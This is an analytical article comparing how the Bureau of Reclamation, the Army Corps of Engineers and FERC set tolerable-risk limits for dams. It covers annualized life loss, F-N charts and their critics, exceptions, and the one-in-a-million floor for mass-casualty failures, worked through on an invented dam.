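When a risk is above its thresholds, Reclamation says there is "increasing justification to reduce or better understand the risks". The 2011 rationale explains that a hard line between tolerable and intolerable risks would be difficult to define because different teams produce the risk estimates by different methods, often from expert judgment. Risk is also only one of the factors that determine what the agency can tolerate. Reclamation used "public protection" rather than "tolerable risk criteria" in the title of its guidelines to keep attention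 on managing risk.

Despite careful wording meant to prevent it, Reclamation came to treat the line as a nearly absolute rule as other staff took over from the original drafters. The drafters had warned that an estimate just below the line justifies action almost as strongly as one just above it. But teams recommended action if the average estimate was above the line and no action if it was below, and managers set priorities by sorting the estimates in a spreadsheet.

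In 2011, Reclamation therefore began requiring a written case for every decision. The case must show why the risk estimate makes sense given what engineers know about the dam. A well-founded case can now justify leaving a dam's estimated risk above the guidelines for now, or repairing a dam whose estimated risk is below them.

The two agencies are more alike in practice than their wording suggests. Like Reclamation, the Corps says that the case for action grows as a risk rises above its limits and weakens as it falls below them. They differ mainly in when they will leave a dam above the limits. The Corps does so only in extraordinary circumstances, while Reclamation does so if there is a good argument for it.

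### FERC's limits for other owners' dams

For the hydroelectric dams it regulates, FERC uses the Corps' limits of 1 in 10,000 for failure probability and individual risk, and 0.001 for annualized life loss, and it also has a line for societal risk. It then adds a second, lower level for risks to life:

| Measure | Unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances | Intolerable unless as low as reasonably practicable | Generally tolerable |
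|---|---|---|---|
| Individual risk per year | 1 in 10,000 or more | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Annualized life loss | 0.001 or more | Between 0.001 and 0.00001 | Below 0.00001 |

If a dam has an annualized life loss of 0.0005, FERC's guidelines treat the risk as intolerable until the owner shows that it is as low as reasonably practicable. The Corps would also look for ways to reduce the risk, so the main effect of FERC's extra band is to put the burden of proof clearly on the owner. This makes sense for a regulator, because the owners it depends on pay for repairs themselves. Even in the lowest band, FERC expects owners to consider further improvements.

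One in a million is also the usual upper limit of HSE's broadly acceptable region for individual risk. FERC adopted the number but does not define any level of dam risk as broadly acceptable.

These guidelines were optional when France and colleagues reviewed them in 2020. An owner could still choose to have its dams judged by the older design standards.

### Applying the limits to the invented dam

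The hypothetical dam has an annual failure probability of 4 in 100,000, which is less than half the limit of 1 in 10,000. It also meets the limit on individual risk. Someone just downstream would have a 15% chance of dying if the dam failed from internal erosion and a 30% chance if it failed from an earthquake. Multiplying each chance by the annual probability of that type of failure and adding the results gives a risk of 7.5 in a million per year, about a thirteenth of that limit.

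But the dam's annualized life loss of 0.0027 is 2.7 times the limit, so the dam doesn't meet the guidelines of any of the three agencies. Its probability of failure is below the guidelines' limit for any dam, and no single resident is in unusual danger, but the annualized life loss is too high because 5,000 people live in the town down the valley.

Internal erosion contributes 0.0012 and earthquakes contribute 0.0015. Each exceeds 0.001 on its own, so the owner would have to reduce both risks to bring the dam below that level. To reach FERC's lowest band, the owner would have to cut the total by a factor of 270.

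### Why 1 in 10,000?

In 2011, the Bureau of Reclamation gave three main reasons for choosing a failure probability of 1 in 10,000: its own history of dam failures, the limits other organizations use, and the ordinary risk of death in the United States.

By the time Teton Dam failed in 1976, Reclamation's 365 dams and dikes had accumulated about 10,300 years of operation. One failure in that time is a rate of about 1 in 10,000 per year, and Reclamation wanted every dam to have a lower failure rate than that in future.

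A single failure is weak evidence of the underlying rate. If the chance of failure had been constant, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800 per year. Teton was also new, and new dams fail more often than old ones. Reclamation cites a 1985 study by G. A. Hatem that found 2.6 failures per 10,000 dam-years among all US dams, but 1.1 among those that had survived their first five years. Studies from 1998 put the rate for these older dams at 0.8. These larger datasets are better evidence than Teton, and they happen to give similar rates.

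Even a precise failure rate would not show what rate is acceptable. FERC's guidelines quote the risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff, who warned that standards based on risks people never chose to take mean "enshrining the injustices of the past in prescriptions of the future". His objection applies only partly to Reclamation, which aimed to improve on the past failure rate. If every dam's chance of failure is below the old average, the new average must be lower. But a limit of 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 100,000 would also have been an improvement, so the past rate can be used to reject a lax limit but not to identify the right one.

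The argument from other organizations traces back to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which had suggested 1 in 1,000 per year as the highest risk of death that workers should normally face. HSE judged that the limit should be ten times lower, or 1 in 10,000, for people outside the industry who bear a risk for society's benefit. The Australian and Canadian dam associations and the New South Wales regulator all adopted 1 in 10,000 for existing dams, but they largely built on HSE's work and did not arrive at the number independently. Reclamation also believes that aviation, nuclear power and other industries use similar thresholds, though it admits that documentation is "extremely difficult to find".

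A common limit gives people similar protection whether they live near a dam or a chemical plant, as the equity principle requires. This is the best of Reclamation's three reasons because it supports a specific number. However, HSE's limit applies to a person's risk of death, so it directly supports the individual limits of the Corps and FERC but not a limit on the probability that a dam fails.

Reclamation replied in 2011 that failure probability and individual risk are roughly equal at its dams, because nearly all of them could kill people. But it noted in the same document that a dam failure typically kills only a few percent of the people in the flooded area. At the invented dam, the failure probability is about five times the individual risk. Reclamation's better argument for limiting the probability of failure is that any failure would damage public confidence, even if nobody died.

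The comparison with ordinary mortality is the weakest reason for the threshold. In its 2022 guidelines, the Bureau of Reclamation divides the 2,854,838 US deaths in 2019 by the population of about 328 million to get an average risk of death of about 0.009 per year. This is 90 times the threshold, so Reclamation concludes that living below a dam whose risk is near the threshold adds comparatively little to a person's risk.

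The arithmetic is correct, but it would support many other thresholds too. A limit of 1 in 20,000 would add even less risk, and a limit of 1 in 5,000 would still be 45 times lower than average mortality. Deaths among the very old also raise that average. Reclamation's 2011 comparison by age found that the threshold was below the death rate of every age group, but the margin is much smaller for children than for the population as a whole. People may also face many small risks at once, and ninety separate hazards at the threshold would roughly double a person's chance of dying.

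The US Army Corps of Engineers uses mortality rates even more loosely. It says its individual limit is meant to keep dams and levees from raising a person's probability of death "above annual mortality rates". Strictly speaking, any additional risk does that. If the Corps means that the risk from the dam alone should be lower than average mortality, a limit of 1 in 200 would be enough.

Cost could also, in principle, determine the threshold. Reclamation says costs rise dramatically each time the threshold falls by a factor of ten. Comparing those costs with the deaths prevented could show where to stop lowering it, but the 2011 rationale contains no such calculation, and the comparison would be close to the net-benefit test that the agencies don't use.

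The other is the total number of failures an owner can accept. Reclamation looked at its whole inventory and was "comfortable" with the overall risk if every dam's annual chance of failure stayed below 1 in 10,000. If every dam were at that threshold, Reclamation's dams and dikes would have one failure about every 28 years on average, and the Corps' larger inventory would have one about every 14 years. If the agencies had derived their limits this way, the Corps would need a stricter limit than Reclamation's.

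### Why 0.001?

The number 0.001 also came from other dam organizations. ANCOLD's 1994 limit corresponded to an annualized life loss of 0.001, and New South Wales and Canada later used similar values. In 2011, partly to be consistent with these limits, the Bureau of Reclamation drew its diagonal from a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of one death to a 1 in 1,000,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths.

Reclamation justified a limit on societal risk by citing society's aversion to disasters that kill many people at once, but that aversion does not explain the slope of the diagonal. Along the diagonal, a failure that would kill ten times as many people must be ten times less likely, so the expected number of deaths stays the same. A limit that reflected the aversion would be steeper. The Netherlands sets such a limit for its chemical industry, where an accident that would kill ten times as many people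 must be 100 times less likely.

Taken as a whole, Reclamation's line is more lenient toward large disasters when measured by expected deaths. It allows 0.0001 expected deaths per year at a dam whose failure would kill one person, 0.001 if failure would kill 100, and 0.01 if it would kill 10,000.

In 2022, the Bureau of Reclamation offered a simpler explanation based on individual risk. It said that the 1 in 10,000 threshold provides a basic level of protection and that the diagonal strengthens it where more people could die. But concern for individuals cannot justify the diagonal, because a resident's own chance of drowning does not depend on how many neighbors would drown too. Requiring a safer dam for a town than for a farmhouse takes an argument about the total number of deaths or the harm a disaster does to society.

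Reclamation acknowledges that it could have drawn the line differently. It says the diagonal's slope and its starting point of 10 deaths matter less than the principle of holding dams that could cause mass casualties to a higher standard. But these choices can decide whether a particular dam passes. If the diagonal began at 30 deaths, the limit on annualized life loss would be 0.003, and the invented dam would pass. If it still began at 10 deaths but had the Dutch slope, the dam's failure probability would be about 18 times the threshold instead of 2.7 times.

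The limit also depends on what counts as one dam. Reclamation adds the risks of a main dam and any dikes that hold back the same reservoir, but it assesses separate reservoirs separately, even if they threaten the same city. A city below three dams, each just under the guideline of 0.001 expected deaths per year, could face almost 0.003 in total. This is hard to reconcile with the aim of giving people equal protection, since total risk is what matters to residents.

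### Who should choose the numbers?

FERC says that society, not a dam's owner, defines tolerable risk, and that FERC acts on society's behalf. It says researchers can find out what society thinks by inferring people's preferences from the risks they already live with or by surveying them. FERC notes that both methods have drawbacks and that the work requires social scientists as well as dam engineers. Recent fatal dam failures in the United States are too few to reveal much, and people may no longer accept risks that they accepted 40 years ago. Reclamation does not cite a survey among the reasons for its numbers.

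France and colleagues consider the tolerable level of risk a political decision that engineers and scientists should not make alone. They credit the agencies with comparing their limits carefully with foreign practice and everyday risks, but conclude that the limits are agency policy and cannot count as public policy without a public or political process. They also think that different sectors of the economy should coordinate their tolerable-risk levels, which had not happened with the dam guidelines. They therefore consider it more important for the agencies to keep reducing risk below the limits wherever reasonably practicable, because meeting a limit that the public never approved does not establish that a dam is safe enough.

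## What does an F-N chart show, and is its limit line consistent?

The Corps' limit on societal risk is a line on an F-N chart, a graph of how likely a dam is to kill at least a given number of people. A dam meets the limit if its curve stays below the line at every number of deaths. However, one dam can exceed the line while another with several times as many expected deaths stays below it.

### Drawing the curve

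F(N) is the yearly probability of a failure that kills N or more people. To draw the curve, an analyst lists every way the dam could fail, sorts the list from most deaths to fewest, and adds up the probabilities from the top.

The invented dam can fail in only two ways. An earthquake failure would kill 150 people and has a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000. A failure from internal erosion would kill 40 and has a yearly probability of 3 in 100,000. Either failure would kill at least 40 people, so F(N) is the sum of the two probabilities, 4 in 100,000, from 1 to 40 deaths. Only the earthquake failure would kill more than 40, so the curve steps down to 1 in 100,000 from 41 to 150 deaths, then to zero above 150.

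An F-N chart plots the chance of N or more deaths, but the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers points out that probability textbooks usually plot the chance of *more than* N. By the textbook convention, the figure at 40 deaths would be 1 in 100,000 instead of 4 in 100,000, because it would exclude the erosion failure, which causes exactly 40 deaths.

The limit line is F(N) = 0.001/N. The Corps adapted it from Australian guidelines. According to the Bureau of Reclamation, the New South Wales version passes through 1 in 1,000 for one or more deaths and 1 in 10,000 for 10 or more. The vertical axis of the Corps' own chart also tops out at 1 in 1,000. The invented dam compares with the line as follows, in chances per 100,000 years:

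| Deaths (N) | Dam's F(N) | Limit | Dam's F(N) divided by limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 41 | 1 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 |

The dam's curve is above the limit line from 26 to 40 deaths and from 101 to 150, so the dam exceeds the limit. An analyst needs to check only the right-hand end of each step, because the curve stays level along the step while the line falls.

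### The f-N chart

Reclamation's f-N chart looks similar but plots points instead of a curve. Each failure mode has a point at its own yearly probability and death toll, and one more point represents the whole dam. On the Corps' version, the whole-dam point is at the average number of deaths per failure. For the invented dam, that point is at 67.5 deaths and a yearly probability of 4 in 100,000, which is 2.7 times the limit.

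Averaging death tolls can hide a rare disaster. In a Bureau of Reclamation example plotted on both charts, one failure mode would kill 34 people about 95% of the time and 225 the rest of the time. The f-N chart plots this failure mode at its average, 43 deaths. The F-N curve for the same dam extends to 225 deaths, with a probability of 1.4 in 100,000, about three times the limit. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers acknowledges that the average tends to be close to the death toll of the most likely failures.

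The F-N curve merges all the failure modes, so an engineer cannot tell from it which one to repair. Reclamation uses only the f-N chart because the agency has found that decision-makers understand it more easily, while the Corps uses both.

The invented dam's F-N curve runs to 150 deaths because two different failures could happen. Neither the width of an F-N curve nor its number of steps measures uncertainty in the estimates, such as how good the estimate of 40 deaths from erosion is. The agencies show this kind of uncertainty with error bars on the f-N chart.

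### What the slope means

Both axes of an F-N chart are logarithmic, so a limit of the form F(N) = L/N^α is a straight line with a slope of −α. The Corps' line has a slope of −1.

The effect of the slope is easiest to see for a dam that could fail in only one way, with probability p and n deaths. The dam meets the line if

$$p\times n^{\alpha}\le L$$

When α is 1, the left side is the expected number of deaths, so a death counts the same whether the person dies alone or with 999 others. When α is 2, as in the Dutch limit for chemical plants, each death is weighted by n, the number of people killed in the same accident, so a death in an accident that kills 100 people counts 100 times as much as a death in an accident that kills one. A steeper line therefore reflects aversion to disasters, meaning a willingness to accept more expected deaths in small accidents in order to have fewer in large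 ones.

The implied weights soon become enormous. Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, converts them into money, starting from a value of 7 million Swiss francs for a single death. With a slope of −2, an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as a loss of about 7 trillion francs. With a slope of −3, the loss would be about 7,000 trillion francs, while the world's yearly output is less than 100 trillion. Høj recommends estimating the indirect harm from large accidents and counting it openly, instead of using the slope of a line to represent it. For instance, a dam failure might ruin a region's water supply or destroy a town that survivors would have returned to, and an analyst can roughly estimate such losses.

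### Does the public fear disasters more?

According to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, society is more averse to a single disaster than to many small accidents, even when the small accidents kill more people in total. FERC repeats this almost word for word and credits it to HSE.

Most survey results show the opposite. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion as a preference for the risk with less spread-out death tolls when two risks have the same expected deaths. It tabulates 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between such risks on behalf of others. In 13, people preferred the more catastrophic risk; three found aversion and three were mixed.

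The wording of the question has a large effect. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatened 600 people. One program would certainly leave 400 of them dead, while the other had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. 78% of people chose the gamble when the experimenters described the results as deaths, but 72% chose the certain outcome when the same results were described as lives saved.

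Rheinberger and Treich warn against generalizing much from these surveys, because the choices were hypothetical, few people are used to making decisions for a whole society, and respondents were usually told to ignore cost. But most of the questions involved fewer than 1,000 lives, the range where the Corps' line applies most directly. The agencies also offer no better surveys to support their own claim.

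There can be good reasons to prefer that people face a danger together. Rheinberger and Treich quote an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and knows that one of the four available aircraft is defective. Each member's chance of survival is the same however they split up, but if they all fly together, it is unlikely that some will survive to grieve for the others. On the other side, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that losing 200 million Americans would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200. His argument is persuasive for losses that would cause a country to collapse, but no dam failure comes near that scale.

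The agencies' best evidence is the Bureau of Reclamation's observation that legislation usually follows when disasters happen more often than society will tolerate, as it did after the American dam failures of the 1960s and 1970s. This gives dam owners a reason to fear disasters, but it doesn't establish that the public would accept more deaths in small accidents in exchange for fewer disasters.

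### From the curve to expected deaths

A dam's annualized life loss is the sum of F(N) over every number of deaths:

$$\text{Annualized life loss}=\sum_{N=1}^{\infty}F(N)$$

To see why, take a failure with probability p that would kill k people. It counts toward F(1), F(2) and so on up to F(k), because it would kill at least that many people. It adds p to the sum k times, for a total of k × p, which is its expected number of deaths. For the invented dam, the sum is 40 × 0.00004 + 110 × 0.00001 = 0.0027, the same figure as before.

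The formula also gives the number of expected deaths that the limit line allows. Consider a dam whose curve runs along the line up to 1,000 deaths and then stops. The separate limit on failure probability holds the curve at 1 in 10,000 from 1 to 10 deaths, so the first ten terms add up to 0.001. The remaining terms are

$$0.001\times\left(\tfrac{1}{11}+\tfrac{1}{12}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{1000}\right)\approx 0.0046$$

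The total is about 0.0056, more than five times the Corps' separate limit of 0.001 on annualized life loss. A dam with a wide range of possible death tolls can touch the line along its whole length, and each tenfold range of tolls adds about 0.0023. If only one death toll is possible, the dam can touch the line only at a single point, where its annualized life loss is 0.001.

FERC overlooks this difference when it labels the region below its F-N line as less than 0.001 lives per year. Every dam above the line has an annualized life loss of more than 0.001, but so do many dams below it.

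### Evans and Verlander's criticism

Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that tests based on F-N limit lines are inconsistent and can give unreasonable conclusions. They based this criticism on the gap between the line and the expected deaths.

A summary by Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, puts the test in a single formula. If C(N) is the limit at N deaths, the score is

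$$v=\max_N \frac{F(N)}{C(N)}$$

and the risk is tolerable if v is no more than 1. The invented dam's score is 1.6, from its worst point at 40 deaths. Everything else about the curve is irrelevant to the verdict.

Suppose Dam A has a 1.2 in 100,000 chance per year of a failure that kills 100 people, and no other way to fail. It exceeds the line by 20%, and its annualized life loss is 0.0012. Dam B's curve runs at 90% of the capped line up to 1,000 deaths. It meets the limit everywhere, but its annualized life loss is about 0.005, four times that of Dam A. An official who relied on the line alone would repair Dam A and not Dam B. In an example from Høj, two curves that both just met the same line differed by a factor of 7.5 in annualized life loss. That gap was larger because the example had no cap on the probability of failure.

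Few real dams are likely to resemble Dam B. The Bureau of Reclamation's worked example has seven possible death tolls, from 15 to 225. At its worst point, the example's curve is about 13 times the F-N limit, while its annualized life loss is 20 times the limit for that measure. The two measures differ by a factor of 1.6 there and 1.7 for the invented dam. A difference of that size could change whether a dam near the line passes, but it would seldom keep a very dangerous dam from being identified.

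Evans and Verlander regard the inconsistency as the more serious fault. They reason that two systems that are each exactly at the limit should together be exactly at a limit twice as high. Their example, scaled down by a factor of 1,000 to suit dams, has one dam with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10 people and another with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 100. Each dam lies exactly on the limit line, but together their chance of killing at least 10 people is 11 in 100,000, which is only 55% of the doubled limit of 20 in 100,000.

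The same arithmetic can make two unacceptable risks tolerable when they are combined. If each dam were 50% above the line, the pair would be at about 83% of the doubled limit, because each dam has its worst point at a different number of deaths and the two excesses don't add together. Expected deaths do, so two dams that each have an annualized life loss of 0.001 have a combined loss of 0.002, exactly twice the limit.

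Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a rule that minimizes expected disutility, or average harm. If each death does the same harm, this means minimizing annualized life loss. A society averse to disasters could give more weight to deaths in large accidents and still judge risks consistently.

### Replies to the criticism

The Corps largely avoids the first problem by also limiting annualized life loss. Dams A and B both exceed that limit of 0.001, so both are unacceptable under the regulation as a whole.

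Every dam above the line also exceeds the limit on annualized life loss. If a dam is above the line at N deaths, it has more than a 0.001/N chance a year of killing at least N people, so its expected deaths a year are more than N × 0.001/N, or 0.001. Apart from failures that would kill 1,000 people or more, for which the agencies have special rules, the limit on annualized life loss is therefore enough to determine whether a dam meets both limits, much as Evans and Verlander recommended.

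This defense implies that the Corps could erase the line without changing its verdicts on those dams. The line therefore adds no protection against disasters, even though the Corps limits societal risk separately because of aversion to disasters. A steeper line would add protection. For example, a dam with a 1 in 200,000 chance per year of killing 100 people has an annualized life loss of 0.0005, which is within the limit. But that chance is five times the probability allowed by a line that starts at 1 in 10,000 for 10 deaths and has the Dutch slope. To adopt such a line, the Corps would need better evidence that the public wants it.

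A second reply is that the agencies already tell their staff not to decide by the numbers alone. This limits the damage when the line gives a bad result, but it doesn't justify the line, because staff could use their judgment just as well alongside a consistent measure.

The F-N chart is still useful despite the criticism of its limit line. Officials can use the curve to calculate annualized life loss, and also to see whether the deaths would come from fairly likely small failures or from a rare huge one. They might, for example, plan evacuations differently for two dams with the same annualized life loss.

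Someone might also defend the line as a set of promises, one for each death toll. A government might promise to keep the chance of a dam failure that kills 100 people below a certain level, whatever the chance of smaller failures. Dam A would exceed that level and Dam B would not, so treating them differently would be reasonable. But the government would have to explain why it chose the level for each death toll, and decide whether it applied to each dam or to all of them together.

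### Adding up many dams

A limit on the risk from each dam does not limit the total risk from all dams. If every one of the Bureau of Reclamation's 360 higher-hazard dams and dikes had an annualized life loss of 0.001, the total would be 0.36 deaths a year, or about one death every three years on average. There would probably be many years without a death and then a disaster.

The total probability of a disaster grows with the number of dams in the same way. The F-N line allows a single dam a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing 100 or more people. If Reclamation's 360 dams were all at that limit and failed independently, the agency would have about a 1 in 280 chance of such a disaster each year. The Corps, with more than 700 dams, would have about a 1 in 140 chance. This matters most for the argument from aversion to disasters. If people fear events that kill 100 at once, they presumably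 care how often such events happen nationwide, but a limit for each dam lets that frequency rise with the number of dams.

Whether a facility meets the guideline also depends on where one facility ends and another begins. Suppose a main dam has an annualized life loss of 0.0008 and a dike has one of 0.0006. If they hold back the same reservoir, Reclamation adds the two, and the total of 0.0014 exceeds the guideline. If they held back two neighboring reservoirs, with the same risks to the same people, each would meet the guideline.

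Letting the limit rise with the number of facilities, as Evans and Verlander's test of consistency does, would not solve this. Two dams would be allowed 0.002 in total, so an owner could double a dam's allowance by dividing it into two on paper. A fixed limit for an owner's whole inventory would prevent that, but it would be stricter per dam for owners of many dams. If Reclamation as a whole had to stay below 0.001, its 360 dams and dikes could average only about 0.000003 each, while an owner of one dam could use the entire 0.001. The larger inventory also supplies far more water and power, so it is hard to see why its total allowance should be the same.

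A limit on individual risk would avoid the problem if it counted every dam upstream of a person's home, because that person's chance of drowning in a dam failure doesn't depend on how the owner divides up the dams on paper. The Corps' current individual limit applies to one dam at a time, so it doesn't avoid the problem.

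## When may a dam exceed the limits, and how are unlikely mass-casualty failures judged?

The Corps may leave a dam above its limits if it decides that the dam's benefits to society justify the danger. Reclamation may do so if its engineers make a convincing written argument for delaying action. The agencies also have special rules for failures that would kill at least 1,000 people but have less than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of happening in any year.

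### Extraordinary circumstances

Under the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' 2014 regulation, a dam may exceed the limits in "extraordinary circumstances," when the government, acting on society's behalf, tolerates the higher risk because of the dam's special benefits to society at large. The Corps, which took this idea from ANCOLD, decides each case on its merits at its national headquarters.

The Corps says a dam might qualify if its failure is very unlikely but would kill many people and do great economic damage, and if the Corps already manages the risk according to the best current practice. Headquarters would scrutinize the confidence placed in the risk estimate and the analysis of failure modes, and would expect the dam to comply fully with the Corps' essential engineering guidelines. The regulation does not expressly exclude a dam with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, but such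 a dam would be a poor candidate however much water or power it supplied.

Without an exception, the Corps must meet the limit whatever the cost, and cost affects only its choice of repair.

Elsewhere in the regulation, the Corps tells its staff that the loss of a project's benefits should not override the need to reduce the risk to life, but under the exception those benefits are the reason for tolerating the risk. The Corps acknowledges this conflict, which it describes as one between equity and efficiency, but doesn't explain how to tell when benefits are special enough. Most large dams supply water, power or flood protection to many people, so how many qualify for the exception depends largely on what headquarters counts as special.

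FERC uses the same phrase and also judges each case separately. It adds that exceptions often arise because no adequate, feasible way to reduce the risk remains. This differs less from the Corps' reasoning than it seems to, because an owner who cannot repair a dam could usually still lower the reservoir or remove the dam, and the main reason not to is that people would lose the dam's benefits.

### Cost as an exceptional circumstance

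The US Army Corps of Engineers has since made the exception easier to justify. Under its planning bulletin *Incorporating Life Safety in to Planning Studies* (2019), which includes risk guidelines for levees, a lack of cost-effective or acceptable ways to reduce the risk may itself count as an exceptional circumstance, and the Corps might then consider the risk tolerable even though it exceeds the limit.

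The US Army Corps of Engineers' 2022 bulletin applies similar reasoning to dams and allows two outcomes for a design. Either the project reduces the risk to tolerable levels cost-effectively, or an exceptional circumstance makes that impossible or "impractical (i.e. costs exceed the benefits)". In the second case, the risk from failures that occur before water flows over the top should be no more than a tenth of the risk from overtopping, presumably because people get more warning of a flood large enough to overtop a dam than of a sudden failure in ordinary weather.

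The hypothetical dam described earlier has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a failure that would kill 20 people. A $50 million repair would save lives worth $200,000 a year. If the avoided property damage and water losses are too small to make up the difference, the repair's costs exceed its benefits. Under the 2014 regulation, the Corps would still have to repair the dam unless the dam brought special benefits to society. Under the 2022 wording, the excess of costs over benefits could be enough for an exception.

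This could undo much of the rule. A limit that applies regardless of cost changes the decision only when a repair costs more than it is worth, because a net-benefit test would approve the other repairs anyway. If excessive cost is also grounds for an exception, the Corps can waive the limit in the only cases where it changes the decision.

The Corps may make an exception in these cases but doesn't have to, and it expects that establishing one will usually take about as much work as a feasibility study. If every option in a planning study would leave a dam above the limits, the planners must explain what causes the remaining risk and whether they could improve the options. One passage in the 2022 bulletin is closer to the old rule, making an exception depend on both the dam's benefits to society and a lack of justified or feasible risk-reduction measures.

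The US Army Corps of Engineers issued the bulletin without withdrawing the regulation, so its staff had two different accounts of when cost can justify letting a dam exceed the limits. The Corps will have to reconcile them when it incorporates the bulletin's successor into the regulation.

### Reclamation's dam safety case

The Bureau of Reclamation needs no clause about extraordinary circumstances, because its thresholds are only guidelines. Its staff rely instead on a "dam safety case", the written argument that Reclamation has required for every decision since 2011. By then, it had learned not to put too much weight on numerical estimates. Its earlier guidelines had a higher threshold for "expedited" action, and in several cases an estimate above that threshold fell significantly when engineers examined the dam more closely. Reclamation abolished the expedited category when it revised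 the guidelines in 2011.

A case has to establish whether the risk justifies action, how urgent the action is, and whether more information would likely change the answer. It covers the loads on the dam, how the dam responds to them, and the consequences of failure.

For example, the invented dam's annualized life loss is 2.7 times the threshold, but the team could argue for delaying repairs because the earthquake estimate depends on untested soil, a few months of drilling would settle the question, and the instruments show no sign of erosion. The dam would stay above the guideline in the meantime. For a dam at half the threshold, the team could argue for immediate action if the water seeping through it had recently turned muddy, which would suggest that soil was washing out. Reclamation gives its highest priority to dams with direct evidence of a failure in progress.

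A dam safety case is therefore about engineering evidence and timing, while the Corps' exception is about whether a dam's benefits justify the danger. A case against taking action also holds only for now, and new evidence can overturn it.

At the Bureau of Reclamation, technical teams propose decisions and managers decide whether to accept them. Reclamation therefore wants the information in a case to be "definitive, rather than balanced". This produces clear recommendations, but a manager who reads one confident argument may not learn how strong the opposing argument was. Reclamation partly addresses this by requiring each team to discuss its confidence in the estimate.

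France and colleagues recommend that the agencies consider the broader safety cases used in other hazardous industries. These would help ensure that an owner had taken all reasonably practicable measures, including surveillance and maintenance, against every way the dam could fail. That is more demanding than justifying a single repair decision.

### Failures that would kill 1,000 people or more

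Holding annualized life loss to 0.001 is difficult when a dam stands above a large population. To meet this limit, a dam whose failure would kill 20,000 people may have no more than a 1 in 20 million chance of failing each year. The Bureau of Reclamation's 2003 guidelines applied the limit even to such dams. By 2011, Reclamation had found that estimating such small probabilities took extraordinary effort and still gave very uncertain results. Analysts had to extrapolate flood and earthquake hazards to probabilities below about 1 in a million per year, where Reclamation judged that the estimates had no reliable basis.

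Australian organizations had already faced this problem. ANCOLD's 1994 limit stopped falling at 1 in a million, and in 2003 ANCOLD raised this floor to 1 in 100,000. It called the floor unprecedented but defended it as the lowest risk that owners could realistically assure. Many old dams were built with very poor technology, and their owners could not make them as safe as a good modern dam. ANCOLD concluded that it had to either accept the floor or abandon the dams.

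The New South Wales regulator had a separate rule for existing dams whose failure would kill more than 1,000 people but had an estimated probability below 1 in a million. It would decide whether these dams needed work by critically reviewing the risks and the costs and benefits of the alternatives.

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers and FERC use a similar approach. The Corps requires an official review of a dam's benefits and risks, following the same procedure as for extraordinary circumstances. Under the regulation, a death toll of 1,000 or more is enough to trigger the review on the F-N chart, but for annualized life loss, the probability of failure must also be below 1 in a million. This difference matters little, because a dam with at least a 1 in a million chance of killing 1,000 people already has an annualized life loss of 0.001 or more and exceeds the ordinary limit.

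In its later bulletins, the Corps promises only to "closely scrutinize" such risks, and the bulletins refer to the average death toll. This could miss a rare disaster at a dam that would usually fail less destructively. Suppose a dam has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a failure that kills 20 people and a 1 in 5 million chance of one that kills 1,500. The worse failure would trigger a review under the 2014 rule for the F-N chart. But the average toll per failure is only about 49, far too low to trigger the bulletins' scrutiny.

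In 2011, the Bureau of Reclamation marked a box on its chart for failures with a probability below 1 in a million and a death toll above 1,000. For dams in the box, officials were to weigh the cost and effort of reducing the risk, possibly with the public's involvement. They might add redundant defenses even if no calculation could show exactly how much these helped. Reclamation warned against using uncertain calculations to avoid a difficult decision. It had considered and rejected two simpler rules. One would have set a probability below which staff did not have to evaluate ways to reduce the risk. The other would have set a maximum death toll, however unlikely the failure, which might have forced the agency to decommission extremely valuable projects.

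### The one-in-a-million floor

In 2022, the Bureau of Reclamation removed the box and set a flat threshold of 1 in a million for all failures that would kill 1,000 or more people. This differs from the cut-off it rejected in 2011 because staff may still recommend practicable measures for a dam below the threshold. The Bureau expects them to look harder for such measures as the potential death toll rises.

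The rules treat two hypothetical dams as follows. The first has an annualized life loss of 0.0004 and the second has one of 0.01.

| Rule | 2,000 deaths, 1 in 5 million per year | 20,000 deaths, 1 in 2 million per year |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 0.001 at any death toll (Reclamation, 2003) | Meets the guideline | Exceeds the guideline tenfold |
| Marked box (Reclamation, 2011) | Officials weigh the cost of reducing the risk | Officials weigh the cost of reducing the risk |
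| Flat floor (Reclamation, 2022) | Below the threshold | Below the threshold, with a stronger expectation of practicable action |
| Special review (Corps, 2014; FERC, 2016) | Officials review benefits and risks | Officials review benefits and risks |

The special review is stricter than the 0.001 limit for the first dam, which would otherwise pass, but it may be more lenient for the second. Reclamation's floor can only be more lenient than that limit.

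The main objection to the floor is that the threshold stops tightening where the consequences are worst. A dam exactly at the floor whose failure would kill 20,000 people has an annualized life loss of 0.02, which is 20 times what the diagonal would allow. The hypothetical dam with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 20 people has the same annualized life loss, but its failure probability is 20 times Reclamation's threshold. Treating the deadlier dam more leniently is hard to reconcile with the agency's principle of holding dams that could cause mass casualties to a higher standard.

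Very low estimates are unreliable, which is a good reason not to extend the diagonal. Nobody could verify that a dam met a requirement of 1 in 20 million, so the requirement would offer little protection. But the same uncertainty makes it hard to know whether a dam is below the floor. A dam with an estimated failure probability of 1 in 2 million might really have one of 1 in 200,000. The New South Wales regulator had little confidence in any estimate below 1 in 100,000, a probability ten times as high as Reclamation's floor. This uncertainty is a better reason for extra defenses and close review, which Reclamation recommended in 2011, than for treating the risk as low.

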